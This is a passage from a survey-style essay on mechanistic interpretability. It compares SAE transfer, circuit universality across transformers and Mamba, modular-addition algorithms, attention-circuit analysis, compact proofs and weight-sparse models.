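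### An SAE score that can mislead

Researchers often judge whether two SAEs agree by the cosine similarity of their matched latents. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether a high score means that an SAE trained on one network also works on another. It used nine Pythia-70M models trained from different random seeds.

At the middle layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann applied one model's SAE to another model's activations, explained variance was negative from the third of the six layers onwards, which is worse than always guessing the average. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best lined up the two models' activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

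The match between latents is puzzling because the rotations looked random, and a random rotation should turn each latent's direction into an unrelated one. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. McCann doesn't explain how the directions could match without the rotation. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights, which Paulo and Belrose suspected of causing similar matches between layers of Gemma 2. The score would then reflect how the SAEs were trained rather than what the networks have in common.

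The success after rotation is also weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems. On a small transformer trained to keep track of brackets, rotation brought explained variance to about 0.98. But Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so an SAE can do well without finding any shared concepts. McCann also measured whether a latent was active on the same tokens in both models, which is a better test. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. This suggests that the models share some but not all of their features up to a rotation.

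All the comparisons were between small networks of the same architecture. Even for these networks, a score based only on the latents' directions poorly predicted whether the SAE would transfer. A score of this kind comparing a transformer with another architecture would need the same functional test of transfer.

### Shared relations and shared computation

If two networks represent the same texts as neighbours, it is probably because the texts are related in a way that helps prediction. The similarity is therefore evidence that both networks learned structure from the data, but it doesn't show how either network computes that structure.

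Sun and Toneva built small transformers that check whether a list is valid, some by sorting it and others by counting its entries. Any network that does this task well has to separate valid lists from invalid ones close to the output, so a similarity measure applied there could show near-perfect agreement between a network that sorts and one that counts.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for such a gap in language models. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models from eight families and compared the activations at the last token of each problem. The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897, 201 problems) than on problems that most got right (CKA 0.830, 224 problems). These raw scores mean little by themselves, because unrelated Gaussian representations of width 2,000 would have a CKA of about 0.9 with so few samples.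 But overlap among the five nearest neighbours showed the same pattern, at 0.645 for the hard problems and 0.584 for the easy ones, compared with about 0.025 expected by chance. Evidently, models can represent a problem in similar ways without solving it in the same way. Mathematics was an exception, with higher CKA on easy problems, perhaps because there are fewer correct ways to do arithmetic.

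Usama and Chang also report that untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. Chance could also explain the result, because untrained networks may spread their activations more evenly over the available dimensions, which would raise the CKA expected by chance. Scores corrected for chance, or neighbour overlap between untrained networks, would be a fairer test.

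CKA between the models was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. The drop is harder to attribute to a high baseline, which can inflate a score but can't produce one this low. The models seem to process a problem in similar ways and differ more as they compute an answer.

When Usama and Chang removed the information about correctness that the models seemed to share, only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers changed. They interpret this as evidence that the models carry the information without using it. But a probe trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model's answers were right only 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. There was little shared information to remove, so the small effect is unsurprising.

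*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) connects representations more closely to outputs by comparing directions according to their effects. For each word, the researchers find the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, and they do the same for the classes of an image classifier. The two sets of directions mostly match after a rotation. The researchers also take a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotate it, and add it to the activations for part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. This changes which object the model reports in that part of the image.

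This test is an intervention, so it shows more than a correlation between similarity tables does. The two models share relations between directions that affect their outputs. But the test starts at one layer and ends at the output, and the models could use different algorithms to reach that layer or to get from it to the output. To find out whether two networks use the same algorithm, researchers also have to compare the intermediate steps.

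## Whether different networks learn the same mechanisms

The argument from generality requires that different architectures compute things in similar ways. Similarity scores can't establish this, so researchers have also compared individual features and circuits. They found a lot in common between a transformer and a state space model, but much smaller networks may solve the same arithmetic task by different methods.

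### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn similar features and circuits on similar tasks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, offered it as the last of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. In four convolutional image classifiers, they found neurons that respond to curves, and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which helps to locate the edges of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only simple features, which almost any vision model could use.

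Olah and colleagues pointed out that two neurons can be highly correlated and still do different things, as when one detects the texture of fur and the other the body of a dog. Better evidence would require researchers to identify the same features in several layers of many models, then show that the weights connecting them have the same structure. If the hypothesis that different networks learn the same mechanisms turned out to be mostly false, researchers could still study circuits, but it would make sense to concentrate on a few important models.

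Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. If only the weak version is true, a correct finding about a circuit in one model may well not hold in others.

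### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Before asking whether two networks share a circuit, one has to decide what would count as the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits can correspond:

- function: their components do the same job
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
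- position: they sit at a similar depth in the network
- relations: their components interact with other components in similar ways
- configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations

In Trott's view only the first is probably necessary, but each further correspondence makes it more convincing that two circuits are the same.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, which form one half of a transformer's induction circuit. The models were Pythia transformers of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran them on a set of English stories and gave each head the score

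R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1),  with i running from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it.

Strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The highest score in each model followed nearly the same curve over training, with an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The position of the heads was less regular than their timing. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

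This was meant to be an easy case, since all the models had the same basic design and training data. Any two curves that rise once at about the same time will also correlate highly, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use the information. Even so, the result about position is a useful warning that a claim such as "layer 3 tracks the previous token" can be true of one network and false of a copy trained from another seed. Researchers who want to use recurrence as evidence should therefore describe their findings by function.

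### Matching the latents of a transformer and Mamba

The most direct test of universality across architectures comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, a state space model with 24. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models, ran a million tokens of text through the models, and recorded how active each latent was on each token. For every Pythia latent i, they then searched all layers of Mamba for the latent j whose activity correlated with it most:

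ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where vᵢ and vⱼ list the two latents' activity over the tokens.

The best of several hundred thousand correlations will be above zero by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore also matched Pythia's latents with those of a random SAE that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity, and its average score had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196. To estimate how high the score could reasonably get, they matched Pythia with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and they also matched two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. The table gives the average of the best correlations, along with some of the variations they tried.

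| Wang and colleagues, Pythia latents matched with | Mamba | Another Pythia model | New SAEs on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Computer code as the text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main experiment, retraining the SAEs alone lowered the average match score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the language model as well lowered it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.044 more. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 4 of Pythia usually had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba. Individual neurons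 matched much less well, averaging 0.291.

The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because searching its 24 layers covers twice as many latents as searching another Pythia model. The effect is probably small, since doubling the size of every SAE raised the Mamba score only from 0.681 to 0.701. A third architecture, RWKV, which combines features of transformers and recurrent networks, matched Pythia less well. The average was 0.61 when Wang and colleagues looked for Pythia's latents in RWKV and 0.49 when they looked for RWKV's latents in Pythia.

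A more serious gap is that none of the baselines is an untrained network. Pythia and Mamba divide text into the same tokens, so untrained versions could easily share many latents that detect a single token, like those Heap and colleagues found in random Pythia models.

The Pythia and Mamba latents that matched best, with a correlation close to 1, typically responded to one word, prefix or punctuation mark. Over a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95. Latents for more complex themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. In one such pair, with a correlation of about 0.36, the Pythia latent responded to kinds of intellectual works and the Mamba latent to long words related to books, videos and events. Below 0.2, most latents had no clear meaning. The matches between 0.3 and 0.8 are therefore more interesting evidence of shared learning, although it is harder to tell whether the two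 latents in such a pair represent the same thing.

### The same induction algorithm in different parts

Wang and colleagues also compared circuits, and this comparison gives stronger evidence of learning. They used random sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again, at which point the model should predict B. To look for the parts of Mamba that produce this prediction, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows the effect of a change along chosen routes through the network.

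Replacing the running state in layer 17 lowered the score (the logit) for B by 8 to 10 points, depending on the distance between the two As. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had hardly any. The researchers then traced the information back to the token after B, where it entered layer 17's state after the layer's short convolution had combined information about A and B. At the second A, the model retrieved B from the state.

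A transformer does the same job with an induction head and a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head attends to the previous token, so B's position also holds information about A. When A appears again, the induction head uses that information to find B's position. In both models, the circuit first associates A with B and later uses A to look up B. Wang and colleagues consider this the same algorithm, but acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative.

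Mamba stores the pair one token late, and the researchers could not explain why. Arora and colleagues found a similar delay in their small Mamba models. The two teams used different models and different texts, so the delay is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment. Transformers don't have this delay, so a good method should detect the difference.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition provides the best-known evidence against universality. The task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by p, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do this with p = 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle:

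E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa),  with w = 2πk/p

for some whole number k. Earlier research had found that a transformer then adds the two angles. This is the Clock algorithm, and it requires multiplication, because

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

Each possible answer c gets the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

Zhong and colleagues described another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. The score for c is roughly

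|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor, which doesn't appear in the Clock algorithm, makes the answer less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 4 and 10 are opposite each other, and so are 1 and 7. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't tell them apart, even though 4 + 10 = 2 and 1 + 7 = 8. The network can compensate by using several circles with different values of k.

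This gave the researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart by their outputs. In a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b. When they isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula 75%. In a standard transformer, the score depended much less on a − b. When they mixed the two designs in varying proportions, the algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of standard attention rose. The switch came at a higher share in wider networks, so changing the width could be enough to change the algorithm.

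Many networks seemed to use neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others may have failed because they mixed several circles together, but in one example the main pattern was a line. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

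### One algorithm after all?

Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. They argue that networks do something similar but looser. Neurons that use one value of k narrow the answer down to a set of candidates that are close together on that circle, neurons that use another value narrow it down to a different set, and the correct answer is in all of them. Adding up m circles gives

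score(c) = Σ cos(2πkₗ(a + b − c)/p),  with l running from 1 to m

Every term equals 1 for the correct answer, while the terms for a wrong answer partly cancel. The number of circles needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of p, and the researchers found roughly this growth in Clock and Pizza designs and in MLPs. They treat Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

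An overlapping team went further a few months later. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock doesn't arise in practice at all. Before the ReLU, they model each neuron in the first layer as

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If the shifts φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons with the same k together represent the sum of the two points on the circle, and the possible sums form the Pizza's disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons represent the two points separately, and the possible pairs form a torus. Neither case gives the circle of added angles that the Clock requires.

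To check this, they downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. Both contained the same disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two designs also had nearly the same distribution of shifts. This is good evidence that the two designs are much more alike than they seemed, at least in the layer where they were supposed to differ.

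The case for full universality is weaker. One design, an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same class of solution because flattening the torus gives the disc. But the pairs 4 + 10 and 1 + 7 coincide on the disc and not on the torus, so a network with the torus doesn't have the Pizza's weakness. Predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong would therefore require a method that distinguishes the two.

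### Two explanations for combining permutations

A related dispute concerns permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Doing one reordering after another gives a third, and a network can learn to predict it. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do this with matrices. Let ρ(a) be a matrix that stands for the reordering a, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining reorderings:

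ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them and gives each candidate c the score tr ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for "a and b combined, then c undone". The score is highest when c is the right answer, because undoing c then exactly cancels the combination of a and b. The same method works for any finite group, meaning a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone in this way. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the Clock algorithm.

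A group usually has several suitable families of matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, which combined reorderings of five items, two families explained 85% of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only the part of the scores explained by those families reduced the network's error by 70%. Networks trained from other seeds learned different families, in a different order. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against the strong version.

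In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on the same problem and described a different algorithm. In their account, a neuron is tied to a set of reorderings, such as all those that move the first item to third place. The contributions of the two inputs cancel when the combined reordering belongs to the set. When they don't cancel, the network becomes more confident in the answers outside the set. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that this account is incomplete. Many choices of weights would make the contributions cancel for the right pairs of inputs, but some would also make them nearly cancel for wrong pairs, and the account doesn't show that the network's weights avoid this.

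The two teams may therefore be explaining similar networks differently, rather than describing networks that work differently. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their explanation with several kinds of evidence, including experiments that removed parts of the network, but this didn't settle the matter. It is hard to say whether two large language models share a mechanism when researchers still disagree about the mechanism of a network with one hidden layer.

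### What a failure to recur means

If networks learn different mechanisms, a correct method will sometimes find a structure in one architecture but not in another. For example, someone might find the disc in an MLP that adds its inputs, then look for it in an MLP that concatenates them and find a torus instead. Finding a torus in the second network would not show that the disc in the first was an artifact.

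In the earlier worked example, a real finding has a 0.8 chance of recurring, and a single failure to recur lowers the probability of learned structure from 0.40 to 0.21. If the chance were only 0.4, the same failure would raise the probability slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44, because it counts mainly against an artifact of the method or data, which would probably have carried over.

The right figure depends on how the finding is described. If it is described as "associate first, then retrieve" in a language model that can do induction, 0.8 seems reasonable after the results on Mamba. The figure is zero in any architecture without attention if the description is "two attention heads in successive layers".

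### How independent the networks are

Finding the same thing in ten models is weaker evidence if the models have a lot in common. Trott points out that the language models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models, since most were built for particular research or commercial purposes. Most model families are transformers, and many share much of their training text. Even Pythia and Mamba, which differ in architecture, were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on other texts, including computer code, but this didn't change what the models had been trained on.

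Shared design can also produce agreement. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes and SAEs succeed on transformers because of how transformers pass information between their parts. The last step of a transformer, for instance, multiplies the activations h by a matrix to get a score for each token. Any property that later parts read in this way corresponds to a weighted sum

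o = w · h

for some fixed list of weights w. If two contexts need the same value of o, their activations can differ only at right angles to w. The information that matters for the property therefore lies along one direction, whatever the context. On this account, finding that properties correspond to directions in Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 is what one should expect from their common design, and each further transformer adds little.

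The theorem assumes that the property can be read linearly and concludes that it has a linear form, so it is less surprising than it may sound. It does not show which properties a network represents. The accompanying experiment is more informative. Saurez and colleagues trained a transformer on modular division and replaced its linear last step with a small MLP. In one run, the network reached about 95% accuracy without arranging the numbers in a circle, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the circle appeared and the probe succeeded. So a network can solve the task without the structure that linear methods detect, if its design allows it.

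A linear last step doesn't guarantee circular embeddings. Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had a linear last step but failed the test for circularity. The design seems to constrain the form in which a network makes its answer available more than how it computes it.

Mamba is not an independent test of this kind of structure because, although it has no attention, it shares the transformer's residual stream, which its layers read from and write to through matrices. Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream. This shared design may explain why SAEs work on both models, but it doesn't explain why matched latents respond to the same tokens. The shared training text and tokeniser more likely explain that, along with whatever the two models learned in common. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare a transformer and a Mamba model trained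 on different texts, and test an architecture without a residual stream.

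## The case for methods built for one architecture

Researchers first worked out an algorithm for induction in transformers by analysing attention heads. The study of induction in Mamba started from that algorithm and found that it carried over, even though Mamba has no attention heads to analyse. Methods built for one architecture can therefore produce findings that apply to others, and some researchers think these methods are the best place to start.

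### The first model is the hard one

In *Why I’m not too worried about architecture-dependent mech interp methods*, Heimersheim argues that the biggest hurdle is to understand any model that writes at least as well as GPT-2. Nobody knows how GPT-2 speaks English, or how to write an ordinary program that does. Heimersheim expects the first success to be much harder than the second, just as a second alien mind would be easier to understand than the first. Understanding an image classifier would not count as the first success, because image classifiers seem much less capable. On this view, a researcher who rejects a useful tool because it only works on transformers makes it harder to understand the first model, in order to save work on later ones that would be easier to understand anyway.

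Heimersheim's argument assumes that something carries over from the first model to the second. If researchers carry over knowledge of particular algorithms, the argument requires different networks to learn similar things, as the case for general methods does. If they mostly carry over skill and experience, the argument depends less on that similarity, but there is also less reason to expect the second model to be easy to interpret.

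One commenter replied that people who ask for general methods usually think that language models may not lead to artificial general intelligence. If they don't, methods tied closely to language models would help us understand something weaker than the systems that matter. The commenter expected some transfer and thought it more useful to discuss how well each kind of work transfers.

Another commenter suggested that we might need only one interpretable model at each level of capability, as long as someone can make a good enough case for using it. For example, we would need an interpretable model as capable as GPT-4, but it would not have to be GPT-4 itself. This further weakens the demand for generality, because developers could choose an architecture to suit the method.

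### What an attention head computes

Knowing the architecture lets a researcher split an attention head into two parts without any approximation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start from the usual description, in which a head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Let xⱼ be the residual stream at token j. The head's output at token i is

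outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ [xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ]

The softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The four matrices appear only in two products. W_QᵀW_K determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OW_V determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits.

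In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, researchers can also express both circuits in terms of tokens. Multiplying by the matrix that turns tokens into activations, and by the one that turns activations into scores for the next token, gives two large tables. The first lists how strongly each token attracts attention from each other token. The second lists how much a token, once attended to, raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Researchers can read some of the model's behaviour from these tables without running the model on any text.

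The tables also explain a kind of mistake. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Where the head looks depends on the earlier token a ("keep") and the current token b ("in" or "at"). What it copies depends on a and on the next token c. The effect is therefore roughly a product,

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

and the head can't match "in" with "mind" and "at" with "bay". It must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

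The decomposition holds for any weights, including random ones, so evidence that a network has learned something has to come from what the matrices contain. For example, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV table to look for heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own score. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure, and the randomly initialised weights seemed to as well. In a trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and appeared to copy. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy.

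With two layers, one head can affect where a later head attends, which is how induction heads arise. To test their account of these heads, Elhage and colleagues used sequences of random tokens repeated three times, which the ordinary statistics of language don't help predict. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

Even for the one-layer model, an exact description is long. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a huge database, where every entry is clear but nobody can hold them all in their head. They also left out biases and layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations. The most serious omission is the MLPs, which contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because many attention heads interact with MLPs, one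 can understand less than a third of a real model from attention alone.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers have used the same decomposition to prove how accurate a very small transformer is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

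The QK circuit makes the head attend more to larger numbers, and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. When a number goes up by one, its attention score rises by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are all 39, the 40 receives about 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If the other three are 35, it receives more than 99%.

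Running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves a model's accuracy without any understanding of how it works. An explanation of the model makes shorter proofs possible. For example, because of the way softmax averages, a proof need only check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself. Even shorter proofs treat many small numbers as a single case, because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

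| Gross and colleagues, average over 151 models | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |

The proof assumes the worst case wherever the explanation doesn't specify something, so a wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. Without a step that exploits how little some parts of the calculation vary, the guarantee in the last row drops to 34.9%. Gross and colleagues also compared models using proofs of the same length, and the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation.

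This test has a built-in randomised control. An untrained network would rarely pick the largest number, so no valid proof could guarantee high accuracy for it. SAE descriptions, by contrast, can score highly even when the network has learned nothing.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* applied the test to networks that combine reorderings of five items, for which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had proposed different algorithms. Neither explanation gave a useful guarantee. The paper's own account adds that the matrices in the network permute a small set of vectors, which both earlier accounts had missed. With that detail, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained models and ran three times faster than checking every input. The earlier accounts may have been incomplete rather than wrong, but their failure to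 give a useful guarantee is a reason to prefer the new one, whichever explanation seems more natural. The new account may also be incomplete for the other 55% of the models.

Proofs about larger models are much harder. Gross and colleagues identify noise with no known structure as the main obstacle. Small errors in different parts of a network may cancel in practice, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for them adding up. When they simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error became so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

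Researchers have also tried to make such proofs less dependent on one model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the proofs can grade a mechanistic explanation regardless of which method produced it. But people have had to write each proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reconstructs several layers from a single set of latents. So far this gives useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a framework that it calls architecture-agnostic, though it certifies attention mechanisms. Its test of whether certification improves pruning used a model with only 1,218 parameters.

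### Transformers trained to be easier to read

Researchers can train a network to suit an interpretability method instead of adapting the method to an existing network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

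They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) transformer that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

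The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough for two. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake, and that the errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. They could also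 make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting extra open brackets in a comment before it.

Sparse models are the closest thing so far to the commenter's idea of building one interpretable model at each level of capability, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models, but hope for a series of them up to the level of GPT-3. They also trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This shows that the translation is useful for control, but it is weaker evidence that the two models independently learned the same mechanism,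 because training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

A weakness of Gao and colleagues' circuit search is that it can find an accurate circuit even for a nonsense task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, used simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

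Some circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one, an attention head that normally attends to the person's name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. Another task was to choose the pronoun that matches the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they used this shortcut, which the full model evidently didn't rely on.

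These results count against the search, not against sparse training. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues had done, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter proposed a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which unused parts to delete, so that a circuit can't succeed just because the deletions happen to cancel out.

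In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by studying single weights. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rule passed only if it applied to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

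By their strictest standard, 15% of the non-zero weights in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues had such a rule. The figure was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained, 1.5% in a dense model of the same architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The procedure runs on all four models but succeeds more often on the sparse ones, and even there most non-zero weights have no short explanation that meets this standard.

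### What it takes for a finding to transfer

The models in the most precise studies are tiny or take a great deal of compute to train. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and expect their method to produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour.

Precise findings can also be specific to an implementation. The mistake with "keep … in bay" occurs because an attention head splits its work between a QK circuit and an OV circuit. This is a true and useful fact about transformers, but a new architecture might have neither circuit, and a network that combined the three tokens differently need not make the same mistake. The proof that reduces sequences to three numbers depends on softmax, so it would also fail for an architecture without softmax.

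Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about transfer should rest on stated causal assumptions. They want researchers to specify the exact quantity a study estimates, the interventions it allows, and which explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, researchers might claim that a model has a mechanism for refusing harmful requests because replacing some activations changes how often it refuses. That result shows that the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that they are necessary for refusal, that they are the only mechanism for it, or that the mechanism will work against new attempts to get around it.

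In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the evidence for them. Readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. The researchers attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

To decide when a finding transfers, Joshi and colleagues use transportability, a branch of causal inference that gives conditions under which an effect measured in one setting will hold in another. They mainly discuss new prompts and new data, but the same reasoning should apply to new architectures. "Changing the stored link between a name and a fact changes the answer" could be true of both a transformer and Mamba, and one can test it in each by intervening, but "Changing what this attention head attends to changes the answer" can't be true of a network without attention heads. On this view, a general claim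 needs a reason to think that the relevant causal relation is the same in both networks, and a count of architectures doesn't provide one. This seems right, but it is still mostly a research plan. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether such conditions can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will affect, and predicting transfer between architectures is probably harder.

### One strict test or many loose ones

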